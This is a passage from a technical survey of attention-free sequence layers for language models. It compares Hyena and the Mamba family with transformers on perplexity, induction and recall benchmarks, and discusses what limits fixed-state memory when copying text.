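For the main comparison on the Pile, Poli and colleagues trained order-2 Hyena models and GPT-style transformers on sequences of about 2,000 tokens. The compute column gives the number of operations for the 15-billion-token run, in units of $10^{19}$.

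| Model | Perplexity, 5 billion tokens | 10 billion | 15 billion | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 125 million parameters | 13.3 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 1.88 |
| Hyena, 153 million | 13.3 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 1.87 |
| Transformer, 355 million | 11.4 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 4.77 |
| Hyena, 355 million | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 3.93 |

At 355 million parameters, Hyena's final perplexity was 0.1 points higher than the transformer's, but it used about 18% less compute, which the paper rounds to 20%. With Hyena's compute, the transformer could have trained on about 12.4 billion tokens. Interpolating between the transformer's runs suggests it would then have had a perplexity of about 9.4, so Hyena was slightly ahead for equal compute. The smaller Hyena model used the saved compute for 22% more parameters, and its perplexity was 0.1 points lower than the transformer's.

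Both kinds of model used standard GPT settings, which probably favoured the transformers, since preliminary experiments suggested that Hyena does better with a slightly lower learning rate. On WikiText-103, an order-3 Hyena tied with a transformer at a perplexity of 18.6, and a deeper, thinner version reached 18.5, matching the H3 hybrid, which has two attention layers. Linderman Lab reported 18.3 for Hyena with S5 filters, so here too the network-generated filters were not essential.

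These are good results for a layer without attention, but the models were small and the training runs were short. Poli and colleagues also trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens. It reached a perplexity of 10.8, but they reported no transformer of that size for comparison.

"Hyena Hierarchy" then tested a Hyena model with 153 million parameters, trained on 137 billion tokens, on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tasks. The paper compared it with GPT-Neo and RWKV models of similar size that had trained on more than twice as much text.

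| Model | Average, no examples | Average, three examples | ReCoRD, no examples | ReCoRD, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | 42.5 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-Neo | 43.8 | 49.1 | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| RWKV | 40.2 | 43.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 |

(The paper prints 41.5 for Hyena's average without examples, but its eight task scores average 42.5.)

On ReCoRD, H3 without attention scored less than half of GPT-Neo's result in Fu and colleagues' evaluation, while Hyena was only 2.3 points behind GPT-Neo in the later Hyena evaluation. The layer may not account for all of the improvement, because the two evaluations scored answers differently, and Hyena's model was larger and trained for much longer than H3's small-scale comparison models. RWKV also came close to GPT-Neo on ReCoRD despite doing badly on the long recall test, so a high score on that test is apparently not necessary for this kind of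 task.

Poli and colleagues described Hyena as having the few-shot abilities characteristic of transformers. Most of the evidence comes from two tasks, which account for about four fifths of the gain in Hyena's average score when three examples were added to the prompt. Its score rose from 1.1% to 26.7% on MultiRC and from 21.2% to 39.4% on WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Hyena's MultiRC answers with and without the examples suggest that the examples mainly taught it to reply "yes" or "no", which is a fairly simple use of the prompt.

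Even so, Poli and colleagues wrote in the appendix that combining Hyena with attention can give better results on sequences of up to about 8,000 tokens if only final performance matters. Together AI later combined the two in its StripedHyena models.

### Longer texts and speed

Hyena was meant for contexts too long for attention, but its evaluation on long text was a single run. Poli and colleagues trained a 153-million-parameter model on the books in PG-19 with a context of 16,000 tokens and reached a perplexity of 14.6. Fu and colleagues reported higher perplexities on PG-19 for a transformer and the H3 hybrid, but those models were smaller and had a much shorter context. Without a Hyena model trained on shorter passages for comparison, it is unclear how much the longer context helped. Even a lower perplexity would not show that the model used details from thousands of tokens earlier, because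 most predictions depend mainly on nearby text.

At 8,192 tokens, an order-2 Hyena layer ran twice as fast as FlashAttention and five times as fast as standard attention. The paper reports that it was 100 times as fast as FlashAttention at 64,000 tokens, while the blog post gives the same ratio for 100,000 tokens. Hyena was slower on short sequences because its Fourier transforms use the hardware less efficiently. It matched the speed of standard attention at 2,048 tokens and that of FlashAttention somewhere between 4,096 and about 8,200. The Hyena language models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so using 18% fewer operations would not have made their training faster than with FlashAttention.

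These measurements are for a layer that processes a whole sequence at once. Hyena lacks the fixed-size state that an SSM can use to generate text one token at a time, because a filter produced by a neural network does not automatically provide one. To compute the next output directly, an order-2 layer has to keep all earlier entries of $z^1$ and $z^2$, which is two numbers per coordinate for every token, as much as a standard attention layer stores in its key-value cache.

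There may be a way to avoid this. Poli and colleagues noticed that trained Hyena filters had a simpler structure than the network could have given them, and suggested using this to speed up generation. If a small SSM can reproduce a trained filter closely enough, the model can go back to a fixed-size state. Its memory use would then no longer grow with the text, but the state would have to hold whatever the model may later need to recall.

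## Mamba and the step to input-dependent memory

A state of fixed size cannot hold everything in a long text, so a model that relies on one must discard some of it. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) built a layer in which the content of each token determines what is kept. Gu had worked on S4 and Dao on H3. They described sequence modelling as a compression problem, which attention avoids by storing the whole context. In their view, time-invariant layers summarise text badly because they apply the same update to a name and to a filler word. They illustrated this with two artificial tasks, selective copying and induction.

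### Why a fixed update fails

In the older copying task, a model reads some letters, then a fixed amount of filler, and then has to output the letters in order. Selective copying scatters the letters among the filler at random. In the sequences below, a dot stands for filler, and the model has to output a, b and c at positions 7, 8 and 9.

| Input | Steps back to a | Steps back to b | Steps back to c |
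|---|---|---|---|
| a b c · · · | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| a · b · · c | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| · a · b c · | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The top row shows ordinary copying. A filter with a weight of 1 six steps back and 0 elsewhere solves it, whatever the tokens are. In the other rows, the distance changes from letter to letter and from sequence to sequence, so no fixed filter works. A time-invariant recurrence has the same problem, because its state fades by the same factor at every token, including the filler.

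Poli and colleagues had said that the gates in H3 and Hyena make a layer's weights depend on its input. Gu and Dao thought gates were not enough here, because a gate can multiply the filler by zero but leaves the letters as far apart as they were. The argument is convincing for a single layer, but H3 could in principle get around the problem with two. The first layer could keep a running count of the letters, and the second could use that count as a key to look up each letter by its number. A model may not learn to do this, however.

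### Selection

S4 starts from an equation in continuous time, and a step size $\Delta$ sets how long each token lasts. The recurrence then uses

$$\bar A = \exp(\Delta A), \qquad \bar B = (\Delta A)^{-1}\big(\exp(\Delta A) - I\big)\,\Delta B$$

in place of $A$ and $B$. In S4, $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ are the same for every token. In Mamba, they are functions of the current token:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{softplus}\big(p + s(\mathbf{u}_i)\big), \qquad B_i = W_B\,\mathbf{u}_i, \qquad C_i = W_C\,\mathbf{u}_i.$$

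Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the whole vector of token $i$, and $p$, $s$, $W_B$ and $W_C$ are learned. The function $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$ keeps the step size positive. Each coordinate of the vector, called a channel, has its own SSM with a state of typically 16 numbers, and all channels share $B_i$ and $C_i$. Gu and Dao left $A$ fixed because it acts only through the product $\Delta A$, which already varies through $\Delta$. They call this dependence on the input "selection".

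The effect of the step size is easiest to see with a one-number state, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$. Write $z_i$ for $p + s(\mathbf{u}_i)$ and $g_i$ for $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, which lies between 0 and 1. Then

$$\bar A_i = e^{-\Delta_i} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z_i}} = 1 - g_i, \qquad \bar B_i = 1 - e^{-\Delta_i} = g_i,$$

so the recurrence becomes

$$x_i = (1-g_i)\,x_{i-1} + g_i\,u_i.$$

A large step brings $g_i$ close to 1, which replaces the old state with the current input, while a small step brings it close to 0, which keeps the old state and ignores the input. The same holds for larger states because every entry of $A$ is negative, so $\exp(\Delta A)$ goes to 0 as the step grows and to 1 as it shrinks. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs have long used gates of this kind.

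Suppose a letter with the value 4 gets $z = 5$, and two filler tokens with the values 9 and 2 get $z = -5$. The state goes from 3.97 to 4.01 to 3.99, so it still holds the letter. A time-invariant layer that halves its state and adds each input in full would go from 4 to 11 to 7.5, and most of that final value would come from the filler. But even with a small step, each filler token erases a little of the letter. At $z = -5$, only about 0.1% of the letter would be left after 1,000 filler tokens. To keep about 90% of it for a million tokens, $z$ would have to be around −16.

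Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that the software Gu and Dao released uses $\Delta_i B_i$ in place of the $\bar B_i$ in these formulas. The two are nearly equal for small steps. For large steps, the old state still disappears, but the weight of the new input keeps growing with the step size. In the example, the code would multiply the letter by about 5 instead of 0.993.

The product of $B_i$ and the input enters the state much as a key-value product enters linear attention, and $C_i$ reads from the state as a query does. H3 did the corresponding multiplications with gates outside its SSM, but it could not erase an old value when a new one arrived. Mamba can erase old values, but a large step clears everything a channel has stored, not just the value that changed.

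### A scan instead of a convolution

With selection, the third output is

$$y_3 = C_3\bar A_3\bar A_2\bar B_1\,u_1 + C_3\bar A_3\bar B_2\,u_2 + C_3\bar B_3\,u_3.$$

In S4, the token one step back has the same weight in every row. In Mamba, its weight changes from $C_2\bar A_2\bar B_1$ in the row above to $C_3\bar A_3\bar B_2$ in this row. No single filter describes the layer, so the layer cannot use the fast Fourier transform.

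Mamba has to compute the recurrence itself, but not one token at a time. Each token turns the old state $x$ into $ax + b$, so a pair $(a, b)$ describes what it does. Two tokens in a row also amount to one such pair:

$$(a_1, b_1) \text{ then } (a_2, b_2) \;=\; (a_2 a_1,\; a_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

For example, four tokens might produce the pairs (0.5, 4), (1, 0), (0, 8) and (0.5, 2). The second pair leaves the state unchanged, and the third resets it to 8. One processor can merge the first two pairs into (0.5, 4) while another merges the last two into (0, 6). Merging those results gives (0, 6), so the final state is 6 regardless of the starting state. Processing the tokens in order from a state of zero gives the states 4, 4, 8 and 6.

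This method, the parallel scan, arranges the merging as a tree. For 1,024 tokens, it needs ten rounds to reach the last state and about ten more to fill in the others. According to *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), with enough processors, the time falls in proportion to their number, apart from a logarithmic overhead. Smith and colleagues had already used a scan in S5, but with a smaller state.

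The other difficulty was the size of the state, which has 16 numbers for every number in the input. Like FlashConv, Gu and Dao's program keeps intermediate results in the chip's fast memory and writes back only the outputs. During training it recomputes the states when it needs them again. This made the scan 20 to 40 times faster than a standard version. The scan was faster than the FlashAttention-2 implementation of attention beyond about 2,000 tokens, and up to seven times faster at 32,000.

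### The Mamba block

A transformer alternates attention with MLPs, and H3 models alternated H3 layers with MLPs. Gu and Dao merged the two kinds of layer into one block. The block projects each token's vector into two vectors, each twice as wide. One goes through a short convolution, a simple nonlinear function and the selective SSM. The other goes through the same nonlinear function and then gates the SSM's output. A last projection restores the original width. Without the convolution and the SSM, this would be a gated MLP of the kind many transformers use. The block keeps H3's gate after the SSM but drops the one before it. Two blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer with its attention and MLP.

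The short convolution descends from H3's shift SSM. It mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it, and *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the result as a local memory that the state update then builds on. Because the block computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from the mixed vector, it can treat a token according to what came just before it, as the induction task requires. In "d a ⊢ f c b ⊢", the layer should take a large step at f only because it follows ⊢. The convolution serves the same purpose as the previous-token head in the induction circuit. Gu and Dao tested many variations of their design but did not report one without the convolution.

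*Geometric SSM* (2025) tests Mamba's selective SSM on a harder induction task, in which the cue is a sequence of several tokens. This is difficult for a mechanism that sets its step size from the current token alone. The test left out the rest of the Mamba block, so a complete layer might do better, at least with cues short enough for its convolution to cover. *Geometric SSM* also disputes the reasoning behind Mamba by proposing a time-invariant model for selective tasks.

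Mamba's memory is small. Two blocks store 64 numbers for each coordinate of the token vectors, about as much as an attention cache for 32 tokens, whereas the H3 language models without attention stored 512. Size apparently matters less than whether the layer can address what it stores. In models of about 370 million parameters, Gu and Dao raised the state from 1 number per channel to 16. This lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 when $B$ and $C$ depended on the input, but only from 9.88 to 9.81 when they were fixed.

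### Selective copying and perplexity

For the selective copying experiment, Gu and Dao used sequences of 4,096 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, including the filler. Each sequence contained 16 tokens to copy. The models had two layers and vectors of 64 numbers, and trained for 400,000 steps. Gu and Dao varied the block and the sequence layer inside it separately, and they repeated most of the combinations in language models of about 350 million parameters trained on the Pile:

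| Block | Sequence layer | Selective copying, % correct | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | S4 | 18.3 | not reported |
| No gate | Selective SSM | 97.0 | not reported |
| H3 | S4 | 57.0 | 10.30 |
| H3 | Hyena | 30.1 | 10.24 |
| H3 | Selective SSM | 99.7 | 8.95 |
| Mamba | S4 | 56.4 | 10.54 |
| Mamba | Hyena | 28.4 | 10.75 |
| Mamba | Selective SSM | 99.8 | 8.69 |

On the selective copying task, gating raised S4's score from 18.3% to 57.0%. Selection helped much more, and a model with a selective SSM was nearly perfect even without gates. The Mamba paper reports no score for attention on this task.

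This comparison changes only the sequence layer within each block, unlike the perplexity comparisons in the H3 and Hyena papers. The layer that solved the task also lowered perplexity by 1.3 to 2.1 points, which is much better evidence that an artificial task reflected a real weakness. The task score is still not a good predictor of perplexity, however. In the H3 block, S4's copying accuracy was 27 points higher than Hyena's, but its perplexity was slightly worse.

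Selection also makes three quantities depend on the token, namely $B$, $C$ and the step size $\Delta$. When Gu and Dao made only one of them depend on the token, perplexity fell from 10.93 to 10.15 with $B$, 9.98 with $C$ and 9.81 with $\Delta$. With all three, it fell to 8.71. They call $\Delta$ the most important, which is true by a small margin, but on its own it provides only about half of the gain.

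### Induction at a million tokens

Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on the induction task with sequences of 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. Mamba used vectors of 64 numbers, and the other models used vectors of 128. For each model, they tried two learning rates and used the better one. Each attention model encoded token positions with absolute encoding, rotary encoding (RoPE), or xPos, a variant of RoPE intended for sequences longer than those in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

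| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, absolute positions | 100 | 58.6 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| Attention, RoPE | 100 | 83.6 | 31.3 | 18.4 | 5.5 | out of memory |
| Attention, xPos | 100 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 23.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Hyena | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
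| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

By 16,384 tokens, every model except Mamba had dropped to roughly 6%, the score expected from guessing among 16 tokens. Mamba's impressive result concerns generalising to longer sequences, since all six models were perfect at the training length. H3 and Hyena are time-invariant apart from their gates, yet they learned the task, so this experiment does not support the claim that such layers cannot do induction. It suggests that what they learned depended on the distances seen in training. The large differences between position encodings suggest the same about attention.

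H3 and Hyena also scored about the same. Gu and Dao remark that this contradicts Poli and colleagues' finding that Hyena was far better at long recall. This strengthens the suspicion that the earlier gap had more to do with training than with what the two layers can represent.

The task requires little memory. Gu and Dao describe their dataset as comparable to the one in the H3 paper, where the cue is always the same marker. The cue almost has to be a fixed marker with these settings, because in 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of 16, any ordinary token occurs about 16 times with different successors and would have no single answer as a cue. A model therefore has to store one token and then ignore everything until the end. A selective layer can do that for as long as its step size stays close enough to zero. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*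 (2024) defines a harder version in which any token can be the cue, provided it has occurred exactly once before. For example, after "a c b d e c", the answer is b.

This test, like the one in the H3 paper, scores models trained on the task itself. Olsson and colleagues instead studied transformers trained on ordinary text, looking for individual heads that could use any token as the cue.

*Mamba* conflates the induction head circuit with the artificial task named after it. Gu and Dao write that the "Induction Heads task is a well-known mechanism", citing Olsson and colleagues, and add that researchers have hypothesized that it explains most in-context learning. The word "hypothesized" makes this more careful than the summary in the H3 paper. Later they call induction heads a simple task that is "surprisingly predictive of the in-context learning ability of LLMs". Olsson and colleagues did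 not test that, since they never compared language models' scores on an artificial task with the models' in-context learning. Gu and Dao also cite them for the choice of two layers, the depth a transformer needs for the circuit.

### Mamba as a language model

Gu and Dao trained Mamba models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and compared them mainly with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, with the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. The accuracies are averages over six tests of common sense and word prediction, with no examples in the prompt.

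| Model | Perplexity on the Pile | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 9.95 | 48.2 |
| Mamba, 370 million | 8.28 | 50.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 7.51 | 55.2 |
| Mamba, 1.4 billion | 6.80 | 59.7 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 6.73 | 59.1 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 6.22 | 63.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 6.51 | 61.7 |

The largest Mamba model did better than a transformer more than twice its size. The H3 hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters averaged 58.0%.

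Some of this lead probably comes from the training recipe. Gu and Dao used newer settings, including a peak learning rate five times that of GPT-3, and found that these alone improved Hyena a lot. Their comparison of models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters is fairer because it includes a modern transformer trained with the same recipe. Mamba was the first model without attention to match that transformer, though it did not clearly beat it. Adding attention layers to Mamba helped only slightly, whereas adding two to H3 had made a large difference. The perplexity results at this scale suggest that selection provides much of what H3 had needed attention for.

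Mamba also generated text four to five times as fast as transformers of similar size. It has no key-value cache, so it can process many more texts at once.

Apart from the induction task, Mamba's million-token results are for DNA and audio, not language. Gu and Dao trained their text models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and of about 8,000 in part of the comparison with the modern transformer. On the human genome, a Mamba model with about 1.4 million parameters predicted better as its context grew from 1,024 to 1,048,576 bases, while a Hyena model got worse. The results were less consistent for classifying DNA from five species of great ape. With a million bases, Mamba was right 72% of the time and Hyena 55%, but with 16,384 bases Hyena led by 41% to 28%. On raw audio, selection made the predictions significantly worse. Gu and Dao suggest that a smooth, evenly sampled signal suits a time-invariant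 layer. This fits their diagnosis, since such a signal has no filler to skip.

### Mamba-2 and the return to linear attention

The scan had one drawback on GPUs, whose fastest units do only matrix multiplication. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, found a form of the selective SSM that could use them. Mamba-2 reduces $A$ to a single number for each head, so the whole state of a head fades by one factor $\alpha_i = \exp(\Delta_i A)$ at token $i$. The weight of token $j$ in output $i$ is then

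$$\Delta_j\,(C_i \cdot B_j)\;\alpha_{j+1}\,\alpha_{j+2}\cdots\alpha_i.$$

The dot product compares a query with a key, and the $\alpha$ factors set how much the layer has forgotten since token $j$. If every $\alpha$ and every step size were 1, this would be linear attention without its normalisation. Mamba-2 thus returns to the operation H3 started from, but how much it forgets now depends on the text.

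The formula also allows faster computation. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), Mamba-2 divides the table of weights into blocks. Within a short chunk of text, it computes the weights directly by matrix multiplication, as attention does, and it passes only the state from one chunk to the next. Dao and Gu report that the core layer runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's. Somvanshi and colleagues note that this figure is for one layer on one kind of GPU, with a state of 64 numbers, and is not the speedup of a whole model.

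*Transformers to SSMs* (2024) lists two further changes to the block. The new block produces the SSM's input and parameters in parallel, which makes a model easier to split across several GPUs, and it has an extra normalisation step to keep large models stable in training. Lahoti and colleagues, again including Gu and Dao, judge that Mamba-2 gave up some expressivity for speed and simplicity. They write that it performs worse than the original Mamba at equal generation speed.

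### Mamba-3 and different tests

Lahoti and colleagues made three changes to Mamba-2, and recall motivated none of them directly. One makes better use of the GPU during generation. When a Mamba layer generates a token, it does about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves, while an H100 GPU can do about 295 on matrix multiplications, so most of the chip sits idle. Mamba-3 can process several inputs and outputs per head at each step, which allows up to four times as many operations in about the same time.

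Another change was a response to an artificial task that doesn't test recall. In the parity task, a model reads zeros and ones and has to say whether the number of ones is odd. Mamba-2 can only shrink its state by a positive factor, so it has no simple way to flip between two answers. Mamba-3 can also rotate its state by an angle that depends on the token. If each 1 rotates the state by 180 degrees, it points in opposite directions for even and odd counts. On a scale where guessing scores near zero, Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity and 87.8% on arithmetic with brackets, while Mamba-2 scored 0.9% on both.

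The remaining change is to the update:

$$x_i = \alpha_i x_{i-1} + \beta_i B_{i-1}u_{i-1} + \gamma_i B_i u_i.$$

The state now takes in the previous token's contribution again along with the current token's, in proportions that depend on the text. This change and the constants added to $B$ and $C$ together made the short convolution unnecessary. In models of 440 million parameters, perplexity was 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it.

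The short convolution was the part of the design that most resembled the induction circuit's previous-token head, and the new term does not replace it exactly. To recall the token after a cue, a layer must store that token under the key of the one before it, but the new update still pairs every token with its own key. However, one layer can copy some of the previous token into the current vector, and a later layer can then do the matching. If trained Mamba-3 models work this way, they divide the job between layers as the transformer circuit does. This is an inference from the equations, and the perplexities show only that a deep model does not need the convolution.

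At 1.5 billion parameters, after 100 billion tokens of web text with a context of about 2,000, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7 |
| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4 |
| Mamba-3, several inputs and outputs | 10.24 | 57.6 |

Recall and induction tests shaped the first Mamba, which its paper describes as building on intuition from selective copying and induction heads. These tests no longer guide the design in the same way. Lahoti and colleagues write that the improvements in Mamba-3 come from the theory of state space models and are "less motivated from associative memory frameworks", and they cite neither of Anthropic's papers on induction heads. They still treat recall as an important measure of the finished model. When models had to find a single fact hidden in a text of 4,096 tokens, twice the training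 length, Mamba-3 succeeded 50.6% of the time and Mamba-2 11.8%.

On real documents, the transformer was still substantially better at retrieval. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this to their model's fixed-size state and expect layers like theirs to be used mainly in hybrid models. In the hybrids they trained, every sixth layer used attention.

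## What the recall tests left out

H3 and Hyena scored almost perfectly on their designers' recall tests, yet H3 without attention did badly when it had to find names in a news passage. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, including Poli and Ré from the Hyena paper, looked for the cause in ordinary text. They trained 17 language models and compared their predictions token by token. Most of the performance gap between attention and its replacements was in recall, the ability the tests were meant to measure.

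### Where the perplexity gap comes from

The models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used attention, H3, Hyena, RWKV or a long convolution without gates. Those up to 360 million parameters were trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, and the two largest on 50 billion. All the transformers followed the design of Meta's Llama models, which is stronger than the GPT-style baseline in the Hyena paper. This helps to explain why Hyena no longer matched the transformers. After 10 billion tokens, the small transformer's perplexity was 0.9 points lower than in the Hyena paper, while the small Hyena model's was only 0.2 points lower.

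To see where the difference arose, the researchers had to find the tokens that call for recall. They counted a token if it completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had occurred earlier in the same text and that appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. If "Tim Rice" occurs twice in an article, the second "Rice" counts. The limit on training frequency excludes pairs like "of the", which a model can complete from memory without looking back. About 6.4% of the tokens in the Pile qualified.

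| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, all tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73 million | 12.99 | 2.41 | 14.76 | |
| Hyena | 72 million | 15.13 | 9.00 | 15.74 | 61% |
| Transformer | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88% |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| Transformer | 360 million | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 | |
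| H3 | 357 million | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 | 66% |
| Hyena | 358 million | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 | 98% |
| Transformer | 1.4 billion | 8.19 | 1.91 | 9.86 | |
| Hyena | 1.4 billion | 9.65 | 3.43 | 11.01 | 40% |

The paper's headline gap of up to 2.1 points is between Hyena and the transformer at the smallest size. On the recall tokens, the transformer with 73 million parameters did better than the Hyena model with 1.4 billion (2.41 against 3.43), although the Hyena model was far ahead on the text as a whole.

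The last column comes from

$$\text{share} = \frac{(\ell_{\text{recall}} - \ell'_{\text{recall}})\, p}{\ell - \ell'},$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss of the model in question, $\ell'$ that of the transformer, and $p$ the proportion of recall tokens. For Hyena with 158 million parameters, the loss on recall tokens is 0.84 higher than the transformer's. Multiplied by 6.4%, that adds 0.054 to the overall loss, slightly more than the whole gap of 0.052, because Hyena is a little better on everything else. The researchers cap such values at 100%.

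The paper reports that recall explains 82% of the gap, averaged over H3, Hyena and RWKV at the three smaller sizes. That figure is probably somewhat too high. Applying the paper's formula to its printed perplexities gives an average nearer 75%, and about 65% instead of 98% for the Hyena model with 358 million parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters, the paper attributes only 40% of the gap to recall and the rest to other tokens. This result comes from a single pair of models, but they are the closest in size to models people use.

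The rule for finding recall tokens is also limited to exact repetitions, so it misses cases where a text introduces a "physician" and later refers to the "doctor". Most of the repetitions it finds in the Pile are within 100 tokens of the earlier occurrence, though the distances follow a power law with a long tail of cases much further back. In one example, an article about the computer game SubSpace, both Hyena and attention completed the name when it had occurred recently, but only attention did so after a gap of more than 1,000 tokens.

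### Many questions and a large vocabulary

To reproduce this weakness in a small experiment, *Zoology* introduced multi-query associative recall (MQAR). For every token $x_i$ in a sequence, the model has to check whether the same token occurred at some earlier position $j$ and, if so, output $x_{j+1}$. In the paper's example the model first reads

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

and then meets the keys A, C, F, E and B again, for which the answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. This is close to Anthropic's original test of repeated random tokens, since any key can serve as the cue and the cue can appear anywhere.

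The older tests had one question, always at the end, and a vocabulary of at most about 40 tokens. The fixed position makes the task easier for a convolution, whose weights depend only on distance. If the question always comes last, a token's distance from it also gives the token's position in the sequence, so the filter can treat keys and values differently. When questions come at many positions, the same distance can lead to a key in one case and a value in another. In the example, A returns after 10 tokens, C after 8 and B after 16, and a single set of filters has to handle all of them.

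MQAR also used 8,192 different tokens, far more than the number of dimensions in a token's vector. This rules out solutions like the one-head-per-key construction for H3.

Simran Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention solved the task at every length with vectors of 64 numbers. The gated convolutions did not get above 90% unless their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. The researchers also analysed a stripped-down layer called BaseConv, which multiplies a linear projection of the input by a convolution of the input:

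$$y = (uW + b_1) \odot (h * u + b_2).$$

With enough layers, BaseConv can imitate any layer made of gates and convolutions, including H3 and Hyena, with a modest increase in size. BaseConv can provably solve MQAR, but the construction in the proof needs more layers as the sequence gets longer, whereas attention needs a constant number. Convolutions whose filters depend on the input also need only a constant number, as long as the number of different distances between matching tokens is bounded.

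It is less clear that asking only one question made the older tests too easy. A model that reads from left to right has to store every pair even for a single question, because any key could come up. *Zoology* changed the number of questions and the vocabulary together. H3 failed the later experiment by Aryaman Arora (not the Simran Arora of *Zoology*) and colleagues, which had an equally large vocabulary but only one question at the end. Hyena also did poorly on it, and its average probability for the right answer never exceeded 30%. The small vocabulary seems to have made the older tests easier at least as much as the single question did.

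The weakness also appeared at a much larger scale. *Zoology* tested RWKV and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on sequences of 1,024 tokens containing 16 to 256 pairs. RWKV's predictions of the repeated values got worse as the number of pairs grew, while Llama 2's stayed about the same. The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison is less controlled than the one on the Pile.

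### How much a fixed state can hold

Some of the difficulty is unavoidable for any model with a fixed amount of memory. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, enough for about 2,050 arbitrary tokens or 1,025 key-value pairs. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and uses the same idea to prove a theorem about copying.

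Suppose a model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$ and then has to repeat it. If its state has $b$ bits, the model can be in at most $2^b$ different conditions when the string ends, so it can produce at most $2^b$ different copies. There are $D^L$ possible strings. The chance of a correct copy is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^b}{D^L}.$$

Once the state is too small, every further missing bit halves the limit. The argument holds however the model updates its state and however many parameters it has, so a better recurrence cannot avoid the limit. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for MQAR, where the number of bits in the state must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

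A transformer avoids this limit because its key-value cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings. At each step it finds the previous occurrence of the last $n$ tokens and outputs the token that followed. An induction head does the same with a shorter cue. The method fails only if the same $n$ tokens occur twice in the string, which becomes very unlikely as $n$ grows. By the counting argument, any other model that copies such strings also needs memory that grows in proportion to their length.

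Real models can be far from the theorem's limit. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit in 44 numbers of 32 bits. The largest Mamba model has 64 blocks, each with 5,120 channels and 16 numbers per channel, for a total of 5.2 million numbers. At 16 bits each, these could hold more than five million tokens. A model cannot use every bit of its state, and much of the state is needed for other purposes. Even so, the theorem would not explain any trouble Mamba has with a few hundred tokens.

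### Copying and looking things up

Mamba has trouble copying strings of even a few hundred tokens. Jelassi and colleagues trained Mamba and transformer models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba learned the task but needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer. The transformers' accuracy fell more slowly, at a rate that depended on how they encoded positions. With the encoding from the theoretical construction, a transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

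The researchers also checked whether that transformer used the method in their proof by inserting repeated passages into the strings, so that a short cue would match in two places. Repetitions of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy fell once they reached five, which suggests that the model was matching about five tokens at a time.

Another experiment changed only the order of the information. The model had to find a short sequence of tokens, the cue, in a string and output what came next. When the cue came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the cue came first, Mamba answered perfectly at every length tested and beat some of the transformers, because it could look for the match and ignore everything else. Mamba's success on million-token induction sequences has the same explanation, since their marker is fixed and the model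 can look for it from the start.

The pretrained language models are the more important evidence, since nobody had trained them for these tasks. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, the transformers that Mamba had beaten on perplexity and common-sense questions:

- In the phone-book test, the prompt listed names and numbers, gave two worked examples and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) was more accurate than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion).
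- In the copying test, the prompt contained a passage of web text twice and then its first word. The smallest Pythia again did much better than the largest Mamba. When the researchers shuffled the words of the passage, which makes it harder to compress, the largest Mamba copied no passage of 300 tokens correctly.
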